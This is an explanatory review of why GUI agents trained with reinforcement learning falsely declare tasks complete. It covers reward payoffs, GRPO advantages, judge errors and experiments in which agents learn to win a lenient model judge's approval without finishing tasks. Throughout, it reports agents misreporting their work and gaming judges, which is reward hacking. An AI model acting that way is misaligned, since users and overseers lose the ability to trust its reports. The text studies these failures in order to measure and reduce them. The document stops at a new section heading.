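# False claims of task completion by GUI agents trained with reinforcement learning

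## What counts as a false completion claim, and how GUI agents are trained

A GUI agent is an AI model that operates a computer or phone through its graphical user interface, looking at the screen and then clicking, typing and scrolling as a person would. A user gives it a task in ordinary language, and at some point the agent stops and reports that it has finished, sometimes when it has not. In one attempt from *JarvisGUI* (2026), a study of agents that work across several devices, the task was to add bullet points to every line of a document in LibreOffice Writer, a word processor. The agent correctly added bullets to part of the text, but its planner, the component that chooses the next step, then judged the task complete while the other lines still had no bullets.

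A false completion claim is a completion action or a message that says the task is done when the computer has not reached the required end state. When the task involves a document, a script in a laboratory can check the document and catch the error. A user at home usually has only the agent's report to rely on, and may well send the document on without opening it.

### How an attempt runs and how it ends

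*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the two standard test environments for these agents, and it describes a typical loop. At each step the agent receives an observation, usually a screenshot, sometimes with an accessibility tree (a text listing of the buttons and fields on the screen). The agent reasons about what it sees and chooses an action. The environment carries out the action and returns a new observation. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including the screenshots, reasoning, actions and final message.

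In OSWorld, most actions are short pieces of Python code that move the mouse or press keys. Xie and colleagues added three special actions: WAIT; DONE, the completion action, for a finished task; and FAIL, for a task the agent considers infeasible. The agent continues until it chooses DONE or FAIL or reaches the step limit, which was 15 in the original experiments and is often 50 or 100 now.

For phones, *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) similarly gives the agent a "status" action for reporting a task as complete or infeasible, and an "answer" action for tasks that ask for information. A claim can therefore appear in an action, an answer or the closing message, and researchers have to decide how to interpret it. *Experience Rot* (2026), which studies tool-using agents in general, uses a word list. A final reply counts as a report of completion if it contains a word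 like "created", "updated" or "successfully" and none from a second set that includes "unable", "failed" and "error". An attempt that hits the step limit has no final reply and counts as making no report. The rule is easy to reproduce but a bit crude, since "I fixed the error and saved the file" would not count as a claim because it contains "error".

The meaning of FAIL also varies. In *VLAA-GUI* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a framework that wraps commercial models in extra checking modules, the agent may use FAIL when a task is infeasible or when something blocks its progress. The prompt in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) is stricter. It allows DONE only when the task is complete, and FAIL only when the task is impossible, not merely hard. Under those rules, an agent that gets stuck on a feasible task has no honest way to stop and can only continue until its steps run out.

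### Imitation first, then reinforcement

Training usually starts with imitation. Developers collect recorded demonstrations of people or other agents completing tasks, and train the model to predict the next action in each one. This teaches the basic moves, but *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), explains that mistakes can compound. One wrong click can lead to a screen that appears in no demonstration, where the model is more likely to err again. If the model errs with a small probability ε at each of H steps, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to H × ε, but the damage can grow in proportion to H² × ε in the worst case. Tripling the length of a task can then multiply the damage by nine.

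In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks itself, and training adjusts the model according to the results. The usual signal is an outcome reward, which is 1 at the end if the task succeeded and 0 otherwise, with no reward for the steps in between. Hu and colleagues put typical attempts at 50 to 200 steps, so a single reward covers dozens of decisions, some good and some bad.

One of the most common algorithms for this is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics problems. For each task the model makes a group of n attempts, and each attempt i receives a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then computes a group-normalised advantage:

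Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its group, with the result divided by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. The model becomes more likely to produce attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to produce those with a negative one. Two other terms in the update formula keep the model from changing too much at once.

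If an agent succeeds in two of eight attempts at a task, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58, whether or not it ended in a false claim. With outcome rewards, every token in an attempt (a small piece of the text in which the model writes its reasoning and actions) gets the same advantage, so the final DONE becomes more or less likely along with the clicks before it. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

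*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which the answers earn similar rewards. A single success in eight attempts earns an advantage of about +2.65, compared with +1 for each success when four attempts succeed. Some researchers have proposed dropping the division for this reason, but that would weaken the signal from rare successes on hard tasks, which may be the most useful signal.

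### Who decides that a task succeeded

All of this depends on a person or a program assigning the 1 or the 0. A rule-based checker is a script that reads files, settings or database records after the attempt. OSWorld has 369 tasks on the Ubuntu operating system, covering software such as office programs, a browser, email and image editors, and Xie and colleagues wrote 134 different evaluation functions for them. One reads the browser's stored cookies to check whether the agent deleted those from Amazon. AndroidWorld has 116 tasks in 20 apps. Its scripts mostly inspect the phone's internal state. If the task is to send a text message, for example, they check for the message in the messaging database. Each AndroidWorld task is a template that the software fills with random names, dates and numbers, giving practically unlimited variants.

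The best model in the original OSWorld experiments completed 12.24% of the tasks, while computer science students who had not seen the tasks or the software before completed 72.36%. In April 2026, Han and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.45% on 361 tasks of the OSWorld-Verified edition. Newer models have come out since, so that figure is better read as a lower bound on the best current score. On AndroidWorld, people completed 80% of the tasks.

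A good checker uses evidence the agent cannot access. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) uses seven imitation websites, including an email service and a shop, and stores a fixed snapshot of each site's data before each attempt. Only the test software, which holds a secret key, can list what has changed since the snapshot.

Writing such scripts is slow (about two hours per task for OSWorld), and for many real websites nobody can write them, because the data is on someone else's server. The alternative is a model judge, a language or vision-language model that reads the trajectory and decides whether the task succeeded. Judges scale well, but they make mistakes. A judge false positive is a failed attempt that the judge accepts as a success. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the judge in *WindowsWorld*, a benchmark of office work across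 several Windows programs, with two human annotators on 100 tasks. Agreement on the final verdict was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). The false positives arose when an action looked successful in the history but another window covered the part of the screen that would have shown that it had failed.

Checkers can also disagree about what the end state is. Han and colleagues describe a task in which the user complains that a slide number is barely visible and asks for it to be red. The agent edited one master slide (a template that sets the look of other slides) and declared the task done. A model judge rejected the claim because the number was still grey and the file was unsaved. The agent then found a second master slide, fixed the colour and declared the task done again. The judge rejected this claim too, but only because the file was still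 unsaved.

But the user never mentioned saving. Under the judge instructions in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), a missing save is a failure only if the task explicitly asks for saving, so the second claim would probably have been true. Some OSWorld scripts save the file before inspecting it. The number of false completion claims therefore depends on how a study defines the required end state, and two studies can label the same attempt differently without either being wrong.

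### Claims set against the true state

Once the end state is fixed, every attempt falls into one of nine cells. An impossible task is one that nobody could complete in the given environment, for instance because a file does not exist. Researchers call these tasks infeasible. OSWorld includes some infeasible tasks on purpose, and the right response to them is FAIL.

| What the agent claims | End state reached | End state not reached | Task impossible |
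|---|---|---|---|
| Done | Correct completion | False completion claim | False completion claim, sometimes with an invented result |
| Not done | Mistaken report of failure | Honest failure | Correct report |
| No claim | Unreported success | Ran out of steps | Ran out of steps |

Partial success goes in the middle column because an agent that did half the work and declared all of it finished has made a false claim, even though both test environments award partial credit on some tasks. It can also be hard to tell whether a case belongs in the middle or right column. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) notes that no automated process confirms that every random variant of an AndroidWorld task is feasible, so an apparent failure may occasionally be an impossible task.

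An agent that reports failure or runs out of steps leaves the user without the result, but it hasn't claimed anything untrue. Researchers often group these two outcomes together. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026), which tests several agents working in parallel, sorts failures into "silent miscompletions", meaning false completion claims, and "honest terminations", which include both deliberate calls to fail() and exhausted budgets. This grouping works for counting false claims, but it would overstate how often agents admit failure, because it includes agents that reached the limit without reporting anything.

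Premature termination, or stopping before the task is complete, overlaps with false claims but is different. The agent in the bullet-point example did both. If it had written that it formatted the first few lines and could not do the rest, it would have stopped early without making a false claim. An agent can also make a false claim without stopping early. In one attempt from *Beyond Sequential Interaction*, the agent recovered from an error in reading the screen, continued and saved its file, but the file failed the check. Another example is an agent that completes every step it planned but exports a document in the wrong format.

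Published failure categories do not always make this distinction. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of desktop agents for blind users, counts both agents that stop too early and agents that fail to stop as termination failures. One agent created the new Excel sheet it was asked for, but never signalled that it was done and went on to create several more. A percentage for this category therefore cannot be used as a rate of false claims.

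A single column of the table can also mislead. In WindowsWorld, an agent from the software company UiPath got the highest score on the impossible tasks, 50%, but completed under 5% of tasks overall. Li and colleagues attribute the high score to the agent's tendency to judge tasks incomplete.

### Three measures that are easy to confuse

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at feasible tasks. It declares 60 of them finished, and 40 of those declarations are correct. The other 40 attempts all fail without any claim of success. There are 20 false completion claims, and at least three ways to report them:

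- As a share of all attempts: 20 of 100, or 20%. This is how often someone who hands the agent a task will get a false report.
- As a share of failures: 20 of 60, or one third. This is how often a failure comes disguised as a success.
- As a share of attempts declared finished: 20 of 60, again one third. This is how much a user should doubt the word "done".

The last two rates are equal here only by coincidence. The 60 failures and the 60 declared completions are different sets of attempts that share only the 20 false claims. A better agent might declare 95 of 100 attempts finished, 80 of them correctly, and fail the other five without a claim. Its 15 false claims would be 15% of all attempts and about 16% of declared completions, both lower than before, but 75% of failures, more than double the earlier share. Someone who saw only the last figure would conclude that the agent had become less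 honest, even though its declared completions were false about half as often as before.

A rate of false claims means little unless its denominator is stated. In one configuration that Han and colleagues tested, 91 false claims amounted to 25% of all tasks, 92% of failures and 27% of declared completions.

None of these measures shows whether an agent intended to deceive, and false completion claims often have a simpler explanation. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026), which compares agents that use the screen with agents that type commands, found that screen-based agents often make a plausible series of clicks and immediately declare success, without checking that the exported file exists or that the program stored the change. If a website displays a confirmation for an order that its database never recorded, an agent that reports the order as placed is repeating what it saw. Evidence of intent would have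 to come from the rest of the trajectory, for example if the agent notes in its reasoning that a file is unsaved and then tells the user it is saved.

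## Why a reward for success alone does not teach honest reporting

A false completion claim earns a reward of 0, but an honest report of failure usually earns 0 too. Training responds only to differences in reward, so it does not favour the honest report when both earn 0. This argument is deduced from how developers define the reward, not from experiments. It assumes that training pushes an agent towards whichever ending earns more on average, which real training does only roughly.

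### What DONE and FAIL pay

Suppose an agent is about to end its attempt. Let p be the chance that the computer is in the required end state, and q the chance that the task is infeasible. The agent doesn't have to calculate either number. p is just how often DONE would turn out right in situations that look like this one. Under the usual rules, the rewards are:

| Ending | End state reached | Feasible, but end state not reached | Infeasible task | Average reward |
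|---|---|---|---|---|
| DONE | 1 | 0 | 0 | p |
| FAIL | 0 | 0 | 1 | q |

If the task is certainly feasible, q is 0, so the expected reward is p for DONE and 0 for FAIL. DONE is therefore never worse, and even an agent with a 99% chance of having failed does slightly better on average by declaring success.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove the same thing about language models that answer questions. They consider tests that give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Abstaining is never the best response on such a test, whatever the model believes about the question, because some guess has a chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this grading.

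The analogy with exams is imperfect, since a GUI agent that doubts its work can often go back and check it. If extra steps carry no penalty, a reward for success favours checking over stopping early. The comparison between DONE and FAIL applies once the agent is going to stop anyway.

FAIL earns a reward when a task is infeasible, so DONE has the higher expected reward only when p, the chance that the agent has completed the task, exceeds q, the chance that the task is infeasible. *ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) counts 30 infeasible tasks among OSWorld's 369, or 8.1%. For an agent that could not tell these apart from the rest, q would be about 0.08 on every task. If p is 0.20, DONE earns 0.20 on average and FAIL earns 0.08, so training favours DONE even though it is false four times in five.

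Adding infeasible tasks to the training set helps, but it teaches the agent to recognise impossible tasks, not to admit that it failed at a possible one. If the agent has botched an obviously feasible task, q is close to 0 and FAIL still earns almost nothing. The incentive can also produce the opposite error. If p is 0.02 and q is 0.08, FAIL earns more than claiming success, so the agent would report that the task is impossible despite a 92% chance that it is feasible.

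Some training sets contain hardly any infeasible tasks, by design. *MobileGUI-RL* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for training phone agents, started with 1,251 generated tasks and kept 436. A task stayed only if an agent in a text simulation of the phone ended by declaring success. This filter is a sensible way to save computation, and without it the two trained agents scored 1.5 and 3.8 percentage points lower on AndroidWorld. But it also removes most of the tasks on which FAIL would have been the right answer. Yang and colleagues instead deliberately generated some infeasible tasks and required the agent to answer FAIL on them.

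The reward also depends on the task's label, which can be wrong. XLANG, the research group behind OSWorld, describes a task to customise the background in the code editor VS Code. The designers had marked it infeasible because the built-in options were insufficient, but models found extensions that could do it. Under the original label, a correct DONE would have earned 0 and an incorrect FAIL would have earned 1.

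Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested nearly the same rewards on text. Their models received a reward of 1 for correctly answering an answerable mathematics problem or for replying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. In the standard version, all of the roughly 40,000 training problems were answerable, so "I don't know" never earned a reward. This training cut refusal rates by more than 80% in some cases. Afterwards, all four models refused at most 16% of the questions in each of three test sets of unanswerable questions.

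The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. One model with 7 billion parameters went from refusing 1% of a set of unanswerable word problems to 81%. Accuracy on answerable problems mostly fell by five points or less, though by up to ten on one small test. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, only went from refusing 0% to 4%. It may have been unable to distinguish answerable problems from unanswerable ones. If so, every problem would have had a q of 0.10, and answering would have earned more reward on average than refusing whenever the model was right more than one time in ten.

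This is decent evidence that the choice of rewards matters, but it comes from text tasks. A mathematics model receives the whole problem at the start, while a GUI agent may have to search several menus to establish that a setting doesn't exist.

### Rewarded, or merely not discouraged

GRPO compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same task. Suppose all eight attempts in a group fail, five with a false DONE and three with an honest report of failure. A correct checker gives all eight a reward of 0, so every advantage is 0 and training on the group does not favor honest reports over false claims. Shi and colleagues discard such groups, as do Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), who train desktop agents on OSWorld tasks in *Beyond Success and Failure*.

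False claims can therefore survive training even if they are never rewarded. If every demonstration in the imitation stage ended in success, the agent has learned to finish with DONE and has had no examples of honestly reporting failure. Groups of attempts that all fail do not change that habit.

Suppose a model judge wrongly accepts one of the five false claims. The accepted attempt gets +2.65, the same as a lone success, and the other seven get about −0.38 each, including the three that reported failure honestly. Training then makes the false claim more likely and the honest reports less likely.

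If only one attempt in a group of n is accepted, it gets an advantage of √(n − 1). Yang and colleagues used groups of 64, so if the judge wrongly accepted one attempt in a group of failures, that attempt would get an advantage of about +7.9. They also dropped groups in which every attempt received the same reward. This is normally a harmless saving, but it meant that a group of 64 failures could affect the agent only if the judge made a mistake.

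These two situations need different remedies. In the first, the reward does not discourage false claims, and a more accurate checker would change nothing because the checker is already right. In the second, the judge rewards some false claims, so a more accurate judge would help. If the judge accepts a fraction f of false claims, DONE earns an average of p + (1 − p)f. With f at 0.2, an agent that has done none of the work still earns 0.2 on average by declaring success.

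*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) warns that treating a judge's verdicts as true can bias learning and make it unstable. Yang and colleagues found that wrongly accepted failures did more damage than wrongly rejected successes, and they hid the agent's messages from the judge because these may contain "hallucinations of success". A judge that reads the messages could reward persuasive writing. Hu and colleagues list the reliability of judges under sustained training as an open problem.

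Some checkers ignore the agent's claim about whether it finished. *OpenComputer* (2026), a set of desktop tasks with automatic checks, scores the final state the same way whether the agent stopped or ran out of steps. The reward is the fraction of checks passed. An agent that passes seven of ten checks gets 0.7 whether it declares the task finished or admits that three things are missing, so a false claim doesn't change its reward.

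Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction for coding agents in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They note that a single reward at the end "does not inherently favor overclaiming", but could do so if reports that merely look successful earn reward. This would be specification gaming, in which a model earns the reward without achieving what its designers wanted. Their alternative explanation is goal misgeneralisation. If a model always did the work it reported during training, it would earn the same reward whether it aimed to complete tasks or to report completion. The difference would appear only later, on tasks where the work takes more effort.

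Goal misgeneralisation in that pure form seems less likely for GUI agents, because they fail often enough in training that their claims sometimes differ from their results. The bigger problem is that many of those failures provide no useful comparison. Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation and measured finished models rather than the effect of training.

### When a correct reward does reduce false claims

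Outcome rewards do discourage false claims in the many groups where some attempts succeed, because false claims then get a negative advantage. Suppose that two of eight attempts succeed, as in the earlier GRPO example, and that the six failures are four false claims and two honest reports. Each success again gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so training makes the false claims less likely. It also makes successes more common, which leaves the agent with fewer failures to misreport.

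But the honest reports of failure get the same advantage as the false claims, −0.58. Training may discourage false claims more often because there are more of them, but the reward does not favour honesty among the failed attempts. The six attempts that ended in DONE have an average advantage of about +0.19, compared with −0.58 for the two that ended in FAIL. If the agent cannot tell its correct completions from its false ones, training on this group makes it more likely to declare success.

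If the agent can tell finished tasks from unfinished ones, training with this reward makes it more likely to output DONE on screens that show finished work and less likely to do so on other screens. When the task is unfinished, the agent may then keep working, which could still earn the full reward, or it may stop in some other way. How much a correct outcome reward helps therefore depends on how well the agent can recognise an unfinished task.

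Training also does not penalize the false claim separately, because all the steps of an attempt share one advantage. If a wrong click at step 12 ruins a document and the agent declares success at step 30, the wrong click, the false DONE and all the correct clicks get the same advantage of −0.58. *ENVS* (2026), a study of how agents search for solutions to long desktop tasks, points out that a failure at the end does not identify which earlier action caused it.

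Many false claims are errors of perception. *OSReward* (2026), a test of judges for computer-use agents, includes several such cases. One agent reached the right statistics page on Yahoo Finance but misread the value it needed. In a spreadsheet task, an agent entered a plausible formula and saved the file even though the result was zero and the source data were visibly nonzero. An agent that misreads a number may reasonably think DONE is correct, so the low reward for honestly reporting failure has little to do with the mistake. Such an agent needs better vision or a habit of checking its work.

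Another case in *OSReward* is harder to explain as misreading. The task required the agent to run "git status", a command that lists changes to a software project. The terminal showed neither the command nor any output, yet the agent described the work as done. Incentives are a possible explanation, though one trajectory can't establish the cause.

### What a penalty would change

Developers can separate false claims from honest failures by giving them different rewards. Suppose a correct DONE earns 1, a false DONE earns −c and an honest report of failure earns 0. On a feasible task, DONE then earns

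p − c(1 − p)

on average, which is more than 0 only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 1, claiming success pays only when the agent is more than 50% likely to be right. With c = 4, the threshold is 80%. If the task might be infeasible and a correct FAIL earns 1, the threshold rises to (q + c)/(1 + c). The agent in the earlier example, with p at 0.20 and q at 0.08, would do better to choose FAIL even with c = 1.

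Kalai and colleagues propose the same rule for exams, but they set the confidence threshold first and derive the penalty from it. For a threshold t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9, and one of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). They also want the instructions to state the threshold, because whether a model should risk a wrong answer depends on the penalty. A GUI agent might be instructed to declare a task done only when its confidence exceeds 80%.

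A developer could instead leave the reward for false claims at 0 and give an honest failure a reward of a, between 0 and 1. DONE then has the higher expected reward only when p exceeds a. Under GRPO, this is equivalent to penalizing false claims by c if a equals c/(1 + c). The two sets of rewards differ only in shift and scale, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. For example, a reward of 0.8 for an honest failure is equivalent to a penalty of 4 for a false claim.

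Experiments on text models give this approach some support. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" could significantly reduce incorrect answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves a more general result for models that state their confidence. If a model already does best under a reward by stating its true confidence, subtracting fixed amounts from that reward can set any desired confidence threshold below which abstaining is the better choice.

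A penalty also gives the group of eight failures a training signal. With five false claims at −1 and three honest reports at 0, the false claims get an advantage of about −0.77 and the honest reports about +1.29. Raising the penalty to c = 4 leaves these advantages unchanged, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the penalty. The choice of c affects the advantages only in groups that also contain a third reward value, such as the reward for success.

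The drawback is that any honest report of failure receives the +1.29, even one made after a single click. On hard tasks, where whole groups fail, the agent could learn to give up immediately and say so. That may be an improvement for the user, but an agent that never tries hard tasks won't learn to do them. One way to limit this is to score the agent's work separately from the outcome. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses one score for how well an agent carried out each part of a task and another for whether the task succeeded. An agent that did everything it could before a website blocked it can then receive a higher reward than one that quit at the start.

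A penalty for false claims applies only when the judge detects them. If the judge accepts a fraction f of false claims and the penalty is c, a DONE with no chance of being right earns f − c(1 − f) on average. With c = 1, this is positive only if the judge accepts more than half of them. A moderate penalty can therefore compensate on average for a fairly unreliable judge, although the false claims it accepts still count as successes.

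### Step limits and rewards for short attempts

Step limits and bonuses for speed can change when an agent stops. If a training setup gives 0 to every attempt that runs out of steps, DONE earns p on the last step and continuing earns nothing, whatever the screen shows. Even without such a rule, a short limit means that training never includes a long attempt that succeeds.

*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) tested how step limits during training affect web agents. The training method imitates the agent's own successful attempts and ignores its failures. An agent trained with a short limit often stopped too early in later tests, although it could have continued for much longer. A limit of 20 steps produced longer attempts, but learning was slower and noisier. The longer limits helped on a complex website that required exploration and made little difference on a simpler discussion forum. The study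 measured the length and success of attempts, so it supports a link between step limits and early stopping but doesn't show how many early stops came with a false claim of completion.

A bonus for short successes reduces the reward for an agent that takes extra steps to check its work. Shi and colleagues multiply the reward for success by a factor that shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, within fixed bounds. Suppose that each step multiplies the reward by e^(−0.05), a reduction of about 5%, and that an agent has a 65% chance of being finished but could check and repair its work with certainty in ten more steps. If success now earns 1, success ten steps later earns about 0.61. Stopping now earns 0.65 on average, so the agent does better to declare success immediately, even though it will be wrong 35% of the time. These numbers are only an illustration, and a weaker bonus would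 favour checking. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the bonus raised success rates, by 6.5 and 9.3 points on AndroidWorld, and they combined it with a penalty for failing early. That penalty depends on the number of steps, so it is the same for a false DONE and an honest FAIL at the same step.

Gu and colleagues warn that general penalties on length may favour short failures over successful behaviour. Their method favours shorter successes and gives smaller penalties to failures that stayed close to a successful attempt for longer. On tasks where all the compared methods succeeded, the untrained model averaged 19.8 steps, a model trained without any preference for shorter attempts averaged 9.1, and a model trained with their method averaged 8.2. Most of the reduction therefore occurred without a length bonus. Fewer steps could mean less aimless clicking or less checking, and the averages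 can't distinguish between the two.

Papers on GUI training often complain about sparse rewards, but usually because they make tasks hard to learn. *ClawGUI* (2026), a framework for training and running these agents, says that a success-or-failure reward "provides little guidance for intermediate steps". Shi and colleagues go further, writing that agents trained on sparse rewards often learn to "'give up' early when facing difficult or ambiguous tasks". The payoffs would lead one to expect this, at least where attempts carry some penalty. However, they publish only success rates, not counts of early exits. Their agents can also end an attempt by declaring either success or failure, so "giving up" could mean either.

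*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), which trains agents to navigate between screens, comes closest to observing the problem directly. Its agents could choose between "click" and "complete", and most of the reward depended on the last turn. Early in one training run, the average output became much shorter while the reward rose quickly. The researchers describe this as reward hacking (earning reward without doing what was intended) and link it to premature termination. When they restricted the agent mostly to clicking, the length stayed stable and the reward rose gradually. The original reward therefore seems to have favoured stopping early, but the researchers plotted length and reward, not how many attempts ended with "complete" on an unfinished task.

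## Experiments on training with a judge that can be wrong

A judge that accepts some failed attempts can reward an agent for declaring unfinished tasks finished. The judge's verdicts are usually the only record of success during training, so how often this happens is hard to measure. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by scoring every training attempt twice, once with the judge that supplied the reward and once with OSWorld's rule-based checkers.

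### Two verdicts on every attempt

Wan and colleagues used GRPO to train agents on OSWorld tasks from three domains, which were the Chrome browser (23 training tasks and 23 held-out test tasks), the presentation program Impress (24 and 23), and the operating system itself (12 and 12). They trained a separate agent for each domain from each of two starting models, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which ByteDance built for operating screens, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model from Alibaba. Each run lasted 75 training steps. Each step covered eight tasks, with a group of eight attempts per task and at most 15 actions per attempt. Each of the 12 operating-system training tasks therefore came up about 50 times in a run, which gave the agent many chances to learn what a particular judge would accept.

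The researchers compared four rewards. One came from OSWorld's own rules, and the other three came from judges. CUAJudge, from earlier work, reads many screenshots together and returns pass or fail. *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a judge of the same name, which picks out the milestones of an attempt, checks each one against the screenshots before and after it, and then has another model look for failures that the first check missed. SeekJudge, the researchers' own judge, turns the attempt into a written timeline and inspects single screenshots to answer specific questions. It returns a graded score instead of pass or fail.

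The double scores are available for Qwen3-VL-8B. All figures are percentage points, averaged over the three domains:

| Reward | Rise in judged pass rate | Rise in rule-checked pass rate | Rise the rules did not confirm | Judged minus rule-checked rate, start | Judged minus rule-checked rate, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's rules | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
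| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

The agent improved about six times as much by CUAJudge's verdicts as it did by the rules. CUAJudge's pass rate was 7.4 points lower than the rules' when training began and 17.7 points higher by the end.

Constant error rates would not produce this pattern. Suppose a judge always accepts a fraction f of failed attempts and always misses a fraction m of successful ones. If the true success rate is G, the judged pass rate is

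(1 − m)G + f(1 − G) = f + (1 − f − m)G

If f and m stay constant, a 5.1-point rise in G raises the judged rate by 5.1 × (1 − f − m), which can't be more than 5.1 points. The judged rate actually rose by 30.1 points. Unless the error rates differ a lot between tasks, the judge must have become more lenient towards this agent's attempts during training. This could happen without any change to the judge's instructions, because the agent's attempts changed.

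For example, suppose that of 100 attempts, 30 succeed, 10 fail but look convincing, and 60 fail obviously. The judge accepts 70% of the successes, 80% of the convincing failures and none of the obvious ones, so it passes 29 attempts, close to the true number of 30. But a convincing failure earns an average reward of 0.8, while a real success earns only 0.7. If training turns 50 of the obvious failures into convincing ones, the judge passes 69 attempts, although still only 30 succeed. The share of failures it accepts rises from 11% to 69%, even though its acceptance rate for each kind of attempt hasn't changed.

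Tests on recorded attempts may give little warning of this. On OmniGUIRewardBench, a fixed collection of attempts that Li and colleagues assembled, 90.5% of the attempts that a GPT-5-mini version of CUAJudge accepted were successes under the rules, compared with 85.3% for SeekJudge. CUAJudge would have looked safer by that measure. The recorded attempts came from agents that had not trained against either judge.

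### Success on tasks the agents had not practised

Wan and colleagues tested the agents every 15 steps on the held-out tasks, again using the rules, and averaged the results of all five tests:

| Reward during training | Held-out success, UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Held-out success, Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's rules | 22.9% | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | 28.0% | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 25.6% |

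Repeated runs of the same setup varied with a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the difference between two rewards on one model has a standard error of about 1.6 points. On Qwen3-VL-8B, CUAJudge's 5-point deficit relative to the rules is therefore probably real, while SeekJudge's 1.5-point lead could easily be noise. Across both models, SeekJudge leads the rules by 3.3 points, with a standard error of 1.15. These standard errors are uncertain, however, because the noise was estimated from only three pairs of runs.

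OS-Themis had the smallest unconfirmed rise of the three judges, but agents trained with it did about as badly as CUAJudge's on Qwen3-VL-8B. At the end of training, it passed 13.9 points fewer attempts than the rules did. A judge this strict withholds the reward from many real successes, so the agent learns less from them. A judge that rejected every attempt would have an unconfirmed rise of zero, but the agent would learn nothing from it.

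Li and colleagues deliberately made the judge strict. They found that adding the model that looks for missed failures raised precision, the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded, from 85.7% to 92.8%, but lowered recall, the share of real successes that the judge accepted, from 88.4% to 82.3%. They kept the model because they expected accepted failures to harm training more than rejected successes.

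OS-Themis did much better in its own paper's experiments. Qwen3-VL-8B's score on AndroidWorld rose from 47.6% before training to 53.4% when an 8-billion-parameter model ran the judge, and to 54.7% with a 235-billion-parameter model. Training with a judge modelled on ZeroGUI's raised the same agent's score to 51.7%, but the comparison is slightly unfair because this judge was given only the last two screenshots, while ZeroGUI's original judge was given all of them. The phone experiments used 96 training tasks, several times as many as any domain in the desktop study. These results show that a strict judge can work, and that OS-Themis's weak desktop results may be due as much to the tasks and the model running the judge as to its strictness.

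### How much the unconfirmed rise can tell

The difference between the two pass rates equals the share of attempts that the judge accepts and the rules reject, minus the share that the judge rejects and the rules accept. At the end of the CUAJudge runs, at least 17.7% of all attempts must therefore have been accepted by the judge but rejected by the rules. The difference of −13.9 points for OS-Themis could mean that it wrongly accepted nothing, or that it wrongly accepted 10% of all attempts and wrongly rejected about 24%. Part of CUAJudge's 25-point rise could also come from rejecting fewer real successes than before.

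The rules make mistakes too. Wan and colleagues ran another judge, OpenAI's Codex, on about 1,000 attempts from OmniGUIRewardBench, and it disagreed with the rules on 71. A person checked these 71 without knowing which verdict came from which source, and agreed with the judge on 48. Some of the successes that the rules did not confirm were therefore probably real. The agent may have done the task in a way that the script did not cover. But 48 errors in 1,000 attempts is about 5%, and errors that are equally common at the start and end of training would not contribute to the rise. For such errors to explain the 25-point rise under CUAJudge, they would have to become far more common during training, and only under that judge.

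SeekJudge also uses a small statistical model to convert its detailed scores into a reward. The researchers fitted this model to about 1,000 attempts by the untrained agents in the same three domains, labelled by the same rules. This adjustment gave SeekJudge an advantage over CUAJudge and OS-Themis, which received none, and probably helped it stay close to the rules. But it doesn't fully explain the held-out results. On Impress with UI-TARS, a version of SeekJudge fitted only to other data reached 36.5%, compared with 38.8% for the adjusted version and 30.4% for the rules.

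With so few tasks, agents can also learn the tasks themselves instead of skills that transfer. The Qwen3-VL-8B agents trained with reward from the rules averaged 56.2% on their training tasks and 30.2% on the held-out ones, while those trained with SeekJudge's reward averaged 48.9% and 31.6%. The experiment is too small to show whether training on thousands of varied tasks would make it harder for an agent to learn a judge's blind spots on particular screens or would expose many more blind spots.

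The researchers smoothed both pass rates, so each plotted value depends on roughly the previous 20 steps. If the two rates were still moving apart when training stopped, the final figures understate the difference.

### Stricter verdicts in ZeroGUI and BlueLM-GUI

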